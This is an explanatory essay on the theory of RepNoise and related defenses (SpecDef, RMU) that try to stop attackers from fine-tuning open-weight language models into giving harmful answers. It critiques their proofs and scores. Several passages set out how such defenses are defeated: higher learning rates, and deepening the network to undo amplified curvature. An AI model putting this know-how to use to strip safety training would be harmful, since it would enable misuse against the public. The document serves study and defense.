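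Repeated runs from the same starting weights $\theta_0$ will follow different paths. A path becomes less probable the more its velocity departs from the downhill gradient. To find the probability of being at some target $\theta_*$ at time $t_*$, Achille and colleagues add up the contributions of all paths that end there. The penalty on each path contains the squared difference between velocity and gradient. Multiplying out that square yields one term that depends only on the two endpoints and others that depend on the route, so the probability splits into two factors:

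$$p(\theta_*, t_* \mid \theta_0, t_0) = \underbrace{e^{-\frac{1}{2D}[U(\theta_*) - U(\theta_0)]}}_{\text{static part}} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} \underbrace{e^{-\frac{1}{2D}\int_{t_0}^{t_*}\left(\frac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2 + V(\theta)\right)dt}}_{\text{reachability}}\, d\theta(t)$$

$$V(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla U(\theta)\|^2 - D\,\nabla^2 U(\theta)$$

The static part compares the loss at the start with the loss at the end. Reachability measures how difficult the paths between the two points are. Its $\dot\theta^2$ term penalizes speed, and the first term of $V$ penalizes time spent where the gradient is large. The last term, the divergence term, depends on the curvature of the loss. Where the loss curves upward on both sides, as in a valley, neighboring paths converge and the target becomes easier to reach.

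For example, with $D = 0.1$ and a straight path of length 1 traveled at constant speed on flat ground, the reachability factor is $e^{-2.5}$, or 0.08, if the path takes one unit of time, and $e^{-0.25}$, or 0.78, if it takes ten. With a constant gradient of size 1 and no curvature, the factor for the one-unit path drops to $e^{-5}$, or 0.007. These figures leave out the static part.

Achille and colleagues tested their theory on image classifiers. As they predicted, a network took longer to learn a dataset when more of its labels were replaced with random ones, which makes the task more complex. Their estimated distances between tasks also correlated with fine-tuning time. Fine-tuning was generally easier from a complex task to a related simple one, such as from 100 categories of objects to 10, than from handwritten digits to the 100 categories. But they derived these predictions from the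 static part alone, leaving out the dynamic part. The experiments therefore support a connection between a task's complexity and training time, but are much weaker evidence for the reachability factor, which the RepNoise argument also needs.

### The simplified formula

Rosati and colleagues treat a harmful fine-tuning attack as a case of transfer learning. The starting point $\theta_0$ is the released model, and $\theta_*$ is a set of weights that minimizes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the attacker's harmful data. If the model is unlikely to reach $\theta_*$ within a given number of steps, the attacker should expect to need more of them. The defender can influence only $\theta_0$, and so looks for starting weights that make the probability as small as possible. For this purpose, the RepNoise paper reduces the formula to

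$$p(\theta_*, t_* \mid \theta_0, t_0) \approx e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]} \int_{\theta_0}^{\theta_*} e^{-\int_{t_0}^{t_*} \nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\,dt}\, d\theta(t)$$

The exponent has to be a single number, so $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ must stand for the size of the gradient here, and the authors' explanation refers to its magnitude. One gradient term now replaces the separate penalties for speed and steepness, and the authors left out the squares and fractions for readability.

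The simplified probability also omits the stochastic factor $D$. Rosati and colleagues argue that this is harmless because restoring $D$ would only make the probability smaller, so starting weights that minimize the simplified probability would also minimize the full one.

They also set the divergence term to zero, which they acknowledge is a strong assumption. If the divergence were strongly negative along the way, meaning that paths kept converging, the attacker could reach $\theta_*$ much more easily than the simplified formula suggests. A loss function that accounted for this would need information about curvature, and they left that to future work. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have since developed a theory of relearning speed based on curvature, and they describe existing defenses as lacking theoretical grounding.

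### Theorem 1 and its proof

The central result of the RepNoise paper concerns weights $\theta_*$ that minimize the loss on a dataset, with inputs $X$ drawn from that dataset. According to Theorem 1, the starting weights that make the transition probability smallest are those that minimize the mutual information between the inputs and the activations:

$$\theta_0 = \arg\min_\theta I(X; Z_\theta)$$

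This would be very useful to a defender, who cannot simulate every possible attack but can train the released model to have uninformative activations on harmful text.

The proof begins with the model's output. In *Non-Transferable Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) wanted to stop people from using a commercial image classifier on unauthorized kinds of data. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the mutual information $I(Z;Y)$ between the representation $Z$ and the true label $Y$ falls when the KL loss between predicted and true labels rises. They assume that $Z$ is connected to $Y$ only through the predicted label $\hat Y$, so the data processing inequality gives $I(Z;Y) \le I(\hat Y;Y)$. As the loss increases, the predictions match the labels less often, and Wang and colleagues conclude that this upper bound falls. With ten equally common classes, perfect predictions carry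 $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about the labels, and random guesses carry none.

The theorem requires balanced classes, meaning every label occurs equally often. Rosati and colleagues apply it to language by treating each token in the vocabulary as a class, although some tokens are far more common than others. They also show that the KL loss equals the ordinary cross-entropy loss when the target is a single correct token, since both reduce to $-\log p$ for that token. They therefore treat gradient ascent on harmful answers as a way to lower $I(Z;Y)$.

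Next, they connect the loss to the transition probability. Raising the released model's loss on harmful text widens the gap between $\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)$ and $\mathcal{L}(\theta_*)$. They treat this gap as a distance the attacker has to cover, although the exponent as written makes a larger drop in loss more probable. They also take a higher loss to mean larger gradients along the path, which reduce the reachability factor. They therefore argue that raising the loss makes the attack harder in both ways.

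The last step uses the fact that $I(Z;Y)$ cannot exceed $I(X;Z)$, so driving $I(X;Z)$ to zero also drives $I(Z;Y)$ to zero. The lowest loss that any decoder can achieve on these activations then rises to $H(Y)$, just as it rose from 0 to 0.69 in the example with one shared code. A released model with uninformative activations must therefore have a high loss on harmful text, and by the previous step, the attacker is unlikely to reach $\theta_*$ quickly.

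Noise is one way to bring $I(X;Z)$ to zero. If the activations follow the same standard Gaussian distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I})$ whatever the text, then $p(z \mid x)$ and $p(z)$ are identical, and every KL divergence in the formula for mutual information is zero. Getting closer to this state also helps, as a standard identity shows:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p(z \mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I}))\big] = I(X;Z) + D_{\text{KL}}(p(z)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,\mathbf{I}))$$

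Neither term on the right can be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information. A defender who could minimize this bound would remove the activations' information about the text. The condition applies to each text separately, so it is stricter than the implementation's pooled MMD comparison.

### Why raising the loss is not enough

Rosati and colleagues include the noise term because gradient ascent can leave $I(X;Z)$ high even when it lowers $I(Z;Y)$. In the example with four texts, the network could keep all four codes and change only its final step to avoid "wallet" and "signature". The loss would rise sharply, but the codes would still identify the texts, so an attacker would only have to retrain the final step.

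Wang and colleagues had the same concern about images. They warned that ascent might change the classifier at the top of the network but have little effect on the feature extractor below it. A few labeled examples could then restore the lost performance. They therefore added an MMD term that pushes the representations of authorized and unauthorized images apart. Rosati and colleagues used the same measure for the opposite purpose, to pull harmful activations toward noise.

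The "adversarial loss" baseline, which has no noise term, gave a result that fits this explanation. Its harmfulness score was 0.64 after the attack with 1,000 examples at $6\times10^{-5}$, which RepNoise withstood. The authors suspect that the adversarial loss had left the structure of the harmful representations intact. However, the baseline also lacks the layer-by-layer ascent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise.

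They mention another advantage of targeting $I(X;Z)$, which is that it can stay positive after $I(Z;Y)$ reaches zero. If four texts map to two codes, and one pickpocketing text and one forgery text share each code, the code carries no information about whether "wallet" or "signature" comes next. But it still carries 1 bit about which text the network is processing. The noise term can remove this remaining information, while the ascent term does not push the network to remove it.

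### What the argument predicts

If the noise works as the theory requires, harmful content should become harder to read from the activations at every layer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, should detect harmful text less accurately. Applying the output head to intermediate layers should also give harmful answers a lower probability throughout the network. A model defended with ascent on the final output alone should change mostly in its last layers. Because the noise term only approaches its target, probe accuracy should decline but not necessarily fall to chance.

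The argument also implies that an attacker will need more steps to bring the defended model above a given level of harmfulness, but it doesn't give an estimate of how many. Theorem 1 identifies the best starting weights without putting a lower limit on the length of the attack, so even with a correct proof, the defender would have to measure durability by experiment. The original formula accounts for the learning rate through $D$, which the simplified version omits, so the argument doesn't predict how the defense will fare as the attacker raises the learning rate. Because $X$ comes from a particular dataset, the prediction covers attacks with similar text and gives no reason to expect protection against a different kind of harm.

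Finally, the early layers should be essential to the defense. A network with many layers forms a longer chain, $X \to Z_1 \to Z_2 \to \dots \to Z_L \to Y$, and by the data processing inequality, later layers cannot recover information that an earlier one has lost. If noise replaced everything that an early layer passes on about a harmful text, all the layers above it would lack that information. If the noise affected only the last few layers, the earlier ones would still hold the information, and the attacker could train the later layers to use it again. Rosati and colleagues call this property the "depth" of a defense. The defender can test for it by applying RepNoise with some layers frozen. Freezing the last layers should make little difference, whereas freezing the first ones should leave the model nearly as easy to attack as before.

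## Whether the argument goes through

The proof of Theorem 1 goes from noise-like activations to low mutual information, then to a high loss on harmful text, and finally to a slow attack. Each step has a gap, and the last also has the wrong sign. RepNoise could still work for reasons its inventors did not identify, but a developer who uses the theorem to choose a training objective needs to know which steps hold.

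The objections to the sign, the bounds and the noise term come from interpreting the paper's formulas, not from published criticisms. The later objections, about injectivity and convergence rates, rest on published theorems, but applying injectivity to RepNoise is also an inference.

### A high starting loss favors the attacker

The static factor in the transition probability is $e^{-[\mathcal{L}(\theta_*) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_0)]}$, or $e^{\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}(\theta_*)}$. Suppose the attacker's training ends at a loss of 1. If the released model starts at a loss of 1.5, the factor is $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65. If the defender raises the starting loss to 6, the factor becomes $e^5$, or 148. This factor alone would make relearning 90 times more probable after the defense.

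The sign matches the original formula by Achille and colleagues, so it is not a copying error. They treat a large drop in loss as helping transfer unless no probable path exists. *The Dynamic Distance Between Learning Tasks*, a 2018 workshop paper by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, also derives an expected training time, which is likewise shorter when the starting loss is higher, other things being equal. On its own, the static factor is smallest for a model that already gives the harmful answers.

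Rosati and colleagues could reply that the reachability factor outweighs the static one, because a higher starting loss means a steeper slope. We can check this with the example from the previous section, a path of length 1 traveled in one unit of time with $D = 0.1$. There, a constant gradient of 1 lowered the reachability factor from 0.08 to about 0.007, or $e^{-5}$, but the static factor was left out. If the path runs downhill, the loss falls by 1, so the static factor is $e^{1/(2 \times 0.1)} = e^5$ and the product of the two factors is exactly 1. On flat ground the product is still 0.08, so the slope makes this path about twelve times more probable.

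Apart from the divergence term, the two factors cancel in this way on any path that follows the downhill gradient exactly. The original formula penalizes only the difference between the weights' velocity and that gradient, so descending a steep slope adds no penalty. The simplified formula doesn't support the claim either. It penalizes time spent on steep ground but no longer penalizes speed, so a path could cross the steep part almost instantly with very little penalty.

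A higher loss doesn't reliably produce larger gradients. The proof cites a theorem by Wang and colleagues to show that it does, but that theorem concerns mutual information. The gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is $p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. Lowering $p$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 doubles the loss, but the gradient only moves from −0.999 to −0.999999. The gradients on the weights also depend on much else, so the loss alone does not determine them.

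Larger gradients can also speed up an attack. In their 2026 paper on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues amplified parts of five weight matrices in Llama-3.1-8B by a factor of 1,000 and compensated elsewhere so that the model's output stayed the same. They then fine-tuned it on BeaverTails at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The runs took 33 steps on average to pass a harmfulness score of 0.6 or become unstable, compared with 293 steps without the amplification. At least one of the three runs became unstable, so the comparison is rough, but the average final score was 0.67. The researchers expected the attack to speed up because larger gradients make training progress faster as long as it does not diverge.

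The RepNoise proof sets the curvature term to zero, although curvature is the part of the original formula that could slow an attacker down. Achille and colleagues found that the most likely paths move more slowly where curvature increases, and that very sharp minima may stop being minima when the training noise is strong.

### Partial removal may miss the part that matters

The step from low information to high loss is sound if the activations carry no information about the text. But training removes only some of this information, so the inequality $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Z)$ guarantees much less.

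Suppose there are 8,192 equally likely harmful texts, half of which continue with "wallet" and half with "signature". If each text has its own code, the activations carry 13 bits about the text and 1 bit about the next word. The defender could merge these codes in groups of eight, combining only texts with the same continuation. The remaining 1,024 codes would carry only 10 bits about the text, but each would still determine the next word, so the best decoder would still reach a loss of zero. The defender could even merge down to two codes without affecting the prediction.

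In RepNoise's defense, the noise need not preserve the one bit that matters. If the groups of eight were random, the same reduction from 13 to 10 bits would leave only about 0.1 bits of information about the next word. The actual outcome depends on how the network reorganizes its activations. Texts about the same crime probably have similar activations to begin with, which would make them the easiest to merge. The ascent term helps here because it acts directly on the prediction.

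The ascent term has its own problem. The proof relies on Wang and colleagues' result that $I(Z;Y)$ falls as the loss rises. This is true between a perfect prediction and a random guess, but beyond that point the information can rise with the loss. Guessing between "wallet" and "signature" gives a loss of 0.69 and no information. A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 0.001 and the wrong one 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, but its predictions carry the full 1 bit, because reversing its choice gives the right word every time.

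With a whole vocabulary, the model can spread its probability over many wrong tokens, so it does not have to produce such a simple reversal. But ascent rewards giving the correct token a reliably low score, which still identifies the token. The information-theoretic argument therefore depends heavily on whether the noise term removes the information that ascent leaves behind.

### Noise for each text or noise overall

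The KL term in the RepNoise paper's equations compares each text's activations with noise. By the identity in the previous section, it equals the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ plus the divergence between the pooled activations and the noise. The implementation uses MMD in place of this divergence and omits the mutual information, which is the quantity the theorem is about.

The small MMD example shows that reducing the MMD can increase the information an activation carries about the harmful answer. When both harmful answers had the activation 2, the activation gave no information about which answer had produced it. After they moved to −0.9 and 1.1, the activation was enough to identify the answer. The move reduced the squared MMD from 0.95 to 0.003 but raised the mutual information from 0 to 1 bit, the maximum for two equally likely answers.

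This difference also arises in variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a code and then reconstruct it. Their designers sometimes compare only the pooled codes with a Gaussian so that the individual codes can stay informative. RepNoise instead needs each individual representation of harmful text to be uninformative.

Rosati and colleagues replaced the KL divergence partly because it is not a true distance measure. A more basic problem is that a language model with fixed weights computes one exact vector for a given text, and the KL divergence between a single point and a Gaussian is infinite. No choice of weights could therefore have minimized the loss as the equations state it.

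Matching the pooled distribution could still damage the harmful representations. The Gaussian samples are new at every step, so no harmful text has a stable target, and similar texts may end up far apart. Later layers that relied on the old arrangement would then receive activations they cannot use. But the network can reach a low MMD without scrambling that arrangement. If the harmful activations already formed a Gaussian cloud with the wrong center and width, the network could match the noise by shifting and rescaling the cloud, and a linear probe would then work as well as before.

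### A network that keeps everything

Language models may be unable to lose information about their input in Shannon's sense. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that different prompts almost always produce different activations. Their theorem covers transformers of the usual text-generating type, with a finite vocabulary and context length and smooth activation functions. The initial weights must come from a continuous random distribution, such as a Gaussian. After any finite number of gradient descent steps with a learning rate between 0 and 1,

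$$s \ne s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s;\theta_T) \ne r(s';\theta_T)$$

with probability one, where $r(s;\theta_T)$ is the final hidden vector at the last token of prompt $s$.

The proof concerns the squared distance between the vectors for two prompts, as a function of the weights. Because the network consists of real-analytic operations (a strong form of smooth), this function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Constructing weights that separate the prompts rules out the first possibility. A random initialization has probability zero of landing in a set with no volume. Gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot compress a region with volume into a set without any. This holds for any sequence of training batches, even one chosen by an adversary. The researchers also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no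 two prompts with the same vector.

In the earlier examples, several texts shared a code, but a real network would give them very similar codes, not identical ones. If every text has its own activation vector, the vector identifies the text, so $I(X;Z) = H(X)$. For 10,000 equally likely harmful texts, that is 13.3 bits both before and after RepNoise. Under Theorem 1, the defender should minimize $I(X;Z)$, but this quantity is then the same for practically all weights.

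The theorem does not cover RepNoise exactly. It assumes ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, whereas RepNoise uses Adam and a different loss. It also concerns the complete hidden vector, while the noise term acts only on the feed-forward outputs. Collisions are also possible if someone gives two tokens the same embedding or rounds the numbers coarsely. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) says that typical language models are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense and counts them as invertible only for a restricted set of inputs. Still, the argument probably applies to RepNoise's complete hidden vectors, because its loss consists of similarly smooth functions.

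### Information that a limited learner can use

The natural reply is that Shannon's measure overstates what an attacker can use. It counts two activations as fully distinguishable even if they differ only in the fifth decimal place, because it places no limit on the decoder. Even a randomly initialized network is injective, so its activations contain all the information about a text although it has learned nothing.

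Usable information restricts the decoder. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of decoders available to the learner. The usable information about $Y$ in $Z$ is the amount by which seeing $Z$ lowers the best loss that these decoders can reach:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(Y)] \;-\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log f(Y \mid Z)]$$

In the first term the decoder has to ignore $Z$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible decoder, the result is the ordinary mutual information $I(Z;Y)$.

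For example, suppose four texts have the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the decoder can split the codes at one point and choose a probability for each side. If the two pickpocketing texts are at 1 and 2 and the forgery texts at 3 and 4, a split in the middle predicts the next word perfectly, and the usable information is 1 bit. If the pickpocketing texts are instead at 1 and 3, and the forgery texts at 2 and 4, the best split separates the first code but leaves a mixture on the other side, and the usable information falls to 0.31 bits. The Shannon information has not changed, and a decoder with three splits could still get the full bit.

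RepNoise is probably best understood as an attempt to make harmful information harder for the later layers to use, while the information remains in the network. Nikolaou and colleagues encountered a similar problem with information that is present but hard to use. The last hidden vector alone determines the prompt, but their algorithm for recovering the prompt tries candidate tokens one position at a time and needs the hidden vectors at all positions. They leave an efficient method that uses only the last vector to future work.

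However, the proof fails under this new definition, because processing can increase usable information. For example, a layer that put the four codes back in order would raise it from 0.31 to 1 bit. The data processing inequality therefore no longer holds, and the proof uses it to get from $I(X;Z)$ to $I(Z;Y)$. The prediction about depth also depends on the inequality, since without it later layers might restore what an earlier one had scrambled.

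A new proof would also have to specify $\mathcal{V}$, the set of decoders considered. For a fine-tuning attack, these are the decoders that the attacker can reach within a given number of training steps. Finding out what they can extract requires running the attack, so usable information describes the goal better but doesn't replace an empirical test.

### Empty activations can be quick to refill

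Even if a defender removed all the information, the attacker could still change the weights, and the activations would change with them.

A network with two weights illustrates the problem. It computes $z = ax$ and predicts $\hat y = bz$, where the input $x$ is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is $x$. The squared-error loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$, so the network is correct whenever $ab = 1$. If the defender sets $a$ to 0, the activation $z$ is 0 for both inputs and carries no information about $x$.

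The time needed to relearn the task depends on $b$. If $b$ is 1, gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 restores $a$ to 1 in a single step. If $b$ is 0, both gradients are zero, so the weights don't change unless something else disturbs them. The two models have the same mutual information and the same starting loss of 0.5, so neither can determine how long relearning takes. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reached the same general view in their 2026 paper on tamper resistance.

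One of the controls in the RepNoise paper also fits poorly with the information account. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialized network, which had no harmful information to recover, on 10,000 harmful examples. Its harmfulness score afterward was between 0.82 and 0.86, depending on the learning rate, while the main RepNoise model scored only 0.12 or 0.13 after the same attacks. If RepNoise worked only by removing harmful information, the defended model should be no harder to train on harmful text than a randomly initialized network.

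The authors did not consider the random network a useful control, because with enough examples it just imitates the text in the dataset. The classifier may well give high scores to poor imitations. But RepNoise prevented even that imitation in the main run, which suggests that it obstructs training, whether or not it also removes knowledge from the model.

### Distance and curvature

The 2026 paper on convergence rates starts from the training process and does not use mutual information at all. Rosati and colleagues apply two standard results on how many steps an optimizer needs. For ordinary gradient descent to bring the size of the gradient down to $\epsilon$, the number of steps is

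$$t \ge \frac{\Lambda^2\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

For Nesterov's accelerated method on a convex loss, the number of steps to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss is

$$t \ge \sqrt{\frac{2\Lambda\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

Here $\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|$ is the distance between the released weights and the attacker's solution, and $\Lambda$ is an upper bound on how quickly the gradient can change, so it is at least as large as the greatest curvature of the loss. Doubling the distance quadruples the first number and roughly doubles the second. Increasing $\Lambda$ a hundredfold multiplies the first by 10,000 and the second by about 10.

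Curvature matters because it limits the learning rate. Suppose a loss has a curvature of 1,000 in one direction and 1 in another. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the remaining error in a direction with curvature $c$ by $1 - \eta c$. With a learning rate above 0.002, the error in the steep direction grows at every step and training diverges. At 0.001, one step removes the error in the steep direction, but the error in the other direction shrinks by only 0.1% per step, so reducing it a thousandfold takes about 6,900 steps. Without the steep direction, the attacker could use a learning rate of 1 and finish in one step.

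The authors see little prospect of slowing an attacker by means other than curvature. A defender could try to trap the optimizer in a poor local minimum, but such minima are rare in deep networks, hard to find, and possible to escape with noisy training. They also consider increasing the distance unpromising, because pretrained weights are already close to good solutions for many tasks and earlier attempts using gradient ascent were ineffective.

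Their own defense, SpecDef, amplifies the largest singular values of selected weight matrices and compensates for the change so that the model's output stays the same. (A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector.) With an amplification of one million, every attempt to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on BeaverTails diverged within about 10 steps, across five learning rates and three seeds. Benchmark scores changed by at most one percentage point even at an amplification of one billion. SpecDef also prevents harmless fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition.

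SpecDef is relevant to Theorem 1 because it removes no harmful knowledge. The released model gives the same answers as before, but ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. Low mutual information is therefore not necessary for resistance, and the two-weight network shows that it is not sufficient either.

The two formulas in the convergence-rate account guarantee only that a certain number of steps is enough in the worst case. They don't prove that every attack on a highly curved loss needs that many, and the amplification of 1,000 appeared to speed up the attack on BeaverTails. The evidence that strong amplification works comes from the observed divergence.

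It is also unclear how much of RepNoise's effect this account explains, because RepNoise has no term that raises curvature. If it leaves curvature low, an attacker can defeat it by raising the learning rate. That would fit RepNoise's failures with some seeds at a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$. In the paper's relearning tests on biology questions, RepNoise offered little protection when the attacker used a higher learning rate.

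### The limit on slowing convergence

The same paper proves that an attacker who understands such a defense can undo it. Let $M$ be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in the defended network. According to the theorem, the attacker can reduce this value to $M^{1/k}$ by making the network at most about $k$ times as deep. If $M$ is one million, tripling the depth brings it down to 100, and making the network six times as deep brings it down to 10. The defender can raise $M$ as far as numerical precision allows, but the depth the attacker needs to bring it back down to a given value grows only with the logarithm of $M$.

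Rosati and colleagues tested this on a small chat model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. Undoing an amplification of 100,000 required about four times as many parameters, and undoing one of 10 million about ten times as many. At the higher amplification, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 GB and time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A similar increase would be a noticeable expense for a large model, but it would not stop a well-funded attacker.

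A companion theorem extends this limitation to defenses other than SpecDef. It assumes that inputs are bounded and that the network's nonlinear parts can amplify a signal only by a bounded amount. Under these conditions, only changes to the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit, so every defense that depends on unlimited curvature is open to the same attack. The authors conclude that controlling the convergence rate cannot provide security guarantees against capable attackers, but they still consider it useful against accidental loss of safety training and against people with little skill or computing power.

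They apply this conclusion to any method that works by making harmful training slow. For RepNoise, this goes somewhat further than the theorems do. The theorems concern changes that increase curvature and preserve the model's output, whereas RepNoise deliberately changes the output on harmful text. If RepNoise works by moving the weights farther from the attacker's solution, reducing the singular values would not necessarily move them closer again. The case against relying on distance is empirical, and the observation that fine-tuning distances are small comes from ordinary pretrained models, not from models trained to resist fine-tuning.

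Parameter redundancy would make it difficult to rely on distance, because the attacker only needs to reach the nearest of many harmful solutions. Moving the model away from one may leave it close to others, and the defender cannot use Theorem 1 to check whether this has happened.

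## Steering dangerous text toward one random vector

RMU trains a model to produce roughly the same random vector for every token of a dangerous text. If the vector were exactly the same every time, it would reveal nothing about which dangerous text the model was given. RMU therefore aims more directly at zero mutual information than RepNoise, which only matches the pooled activations to noise. Li and colleagues based the method on their experiments, not on information theory. Unusually large activations on hazardous text in an early layer seemed to leave the later layers unable to process that text, and they designed the loss to produce this effect.

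### The forget loss and the retain loss

Before training, the defender draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate of the activations and rescales the resulting vector to length 1. This vector $\mathbf{u}$ stays the same throughout training. The target is $c\,\mathbf{u}$, where the coefficient $c$ sets the length. For a text $x_f$ of $L_f$ tokens from the forget set, the forget loss is the average squared distance to the target at a chosen layer $\ell$:

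$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the hidden vector for token $t$ after layer $\ell$. The retain loss compares the activations on harmless text with those of a frozen copy of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\|_2^2\right]$$

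RMU minimizes $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, and neither term depends on the model's predictions. RepNoise's stability term allows activations on harmless text to drift as long as the predictions stay good, whereas RMU keeps those activations close to their original values.

The forget set consists of ordinary documents, with research papers for biology and filtered material from the code-sharing site GitHub for cybersecurity. Training alternates between the two subjects and never uses the WMDP questions, although the specialists wrote the biology questions from the same papers. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues left chemistry out because they were unsure that the safety benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

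Suppose activations have only three coordinates and the random draw is (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Its length is 0.6, so $\mathbf{u}$ = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), and with $c = 6$ the target is (2, 4, 4). A token from a virology paper has the activation (2, 1, 0), which differs from the target by (0, −3, −4), so the forget loss is 9 + 16 = 25. The gradient with respect to the activation is twice that difference. A step of size 0.1 against the gradient moves the activation to (2, 1.6, 0.8) and lowers the loss to 16. The step also increases the activation's length from 2.2 to 2.7 and its cosine similarity with $\mathbf{u}$ from 0.60 to 0.84.

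Another dangerous token at (5, 0, 4) also starts with a loss of 25, and the same kind of step moves it to (4.4, 0.8, 4). The distance between the two tokens shrinks from 5.1 to 4.1. After ten steps it would be about 0.5, and the later layers would have little difference left to distinguish the tokens.

The optimizer can only change weights, and harmless text passes through the same weights. Suppose the first step also shifts a harmless token by (0, 0.1, 0.2). The retain loss is then only 0.05, but with $\alpha$ = 1,200 it adds 60 to the total. This is far more than the 9-point drop in the forget loss, so the next updates will mostly move the harmless token back. The model can lower both losses only by learning to treat harmful and harmless text differently.

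### Settings and scores

The usual settings for the 7-billion-parameter chat model Zephyr-7B are layer 7, $c = 6.5$ and $\alpha$ = 1,200. Only layers 5 to 7 change, and according to the informal research note *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, the code modifies only the output matrices of their feed-forward blocks. Some descriptions place the target at layer 8, but the note clarifies that the code uses the output of layer 7, which is the input to layer 8.

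Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024) reproduced the method in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, using 500 training steps, batches of four texts, and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$. They truncated biology texts at 512 tokens and cybersecurity texts at 768. The procedure takes fairly little computation because the loss uses activations from only one layer and training updates only three layers.

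The table shows scores before and after RMU, as reported by Li and colleagues. The WMDP and MMLU scores are percentages, and MT-Bench is a test of conversational ability.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

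The starting scores differ slightly from those given earlier, probably because the benchmark changed between versions. The benchmark that Li and colleagues eventually published has 3,668 questions.

RMU removed between 79% and 89% of each model's advantage over guessing and lowered MMLU scores by an average of one or two points. The drop was larger in subjects close to the forget set, such as virology. The three older unlearning methods in the comparison did much worse on Zephyr-7B. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, only lowered the biology score to 43.8%, and the resulting model's MT-Bench score of 1.43 suggests that it could barely hold a conversation.

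Researchers still use RMU as a baseline, including in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), but it no longer has the best scores. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a method that reached lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5B, with slightly higher MMLU accuracy. None of these figures come from tests in which an attacker retrains the model, and Li and colleagues had warned that their related method, CUT, does not prevent relearning in open models.

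### Why the answers become wrong or incoherent

The layers above layer 7 keep their original weights, which were trained on activations that differ from token to token. On dangerous text, these layers now receive nearly the same vector at every position. In one example from the research note, someone asks how a processor feature called Thumb mode affects exploit development. The original Zephyr-7B describes a 16-bit instruction set, while the RMU version's answer begins "Some, such as as in U, that is to be a after".

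The target vector's length matters as well as its direction. The note's author compared the two models' activations and found a clear jump in length at the trained layer. He or she described the model as flooding its own computation with "junk". A transformer of this type rescales each vector to a standard length before every block. Suppose a token's original activation has length 2 and the model adds a junk vector of length 6.5 at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original content is only about 29% as large as it would be without the junk. Later layers would then receive a weak signal even if all the original content remained.

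Huu-Tien and colleagues analyze the ideal case, in which the activation on dangerous text is $c\,\mathbf{u} + \epsilon$ with a small random error $\epsilon$ of variance $\eta$. Let $g$ stand for all the later layers, $J$ for the matrix of their sensitivities to small changes at $c\,\mathbf{u}$, and $W$ for the unembedding matrix. To a first approximation, the scores for the next token follow the distribution

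$$\mathcal{N}\big(W g(c\,\mathbf{u}),\; \eta\, W J J^\top W^\top\big)$$

The mean is the same for every dangerous prompt. If the error is tiny, the model will choose the same letter on every WMDP question. If the error is larger, the letter will vary for reasons unrelated to the question. Both patterns score about 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

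To test whether RMU makes the model less confident, the researchers had the model generate 30 tokens for each of 3,260 WMDP questions and recorded the highest score at each token. These maximum scores were lower and less spread out after RMU. This fits the theory but does not quite establish lower confidence, because probabilities depend on the differences between scores. For example, subtracting 5 from every score would lower the maximum but leave all the probabilities unchanged.

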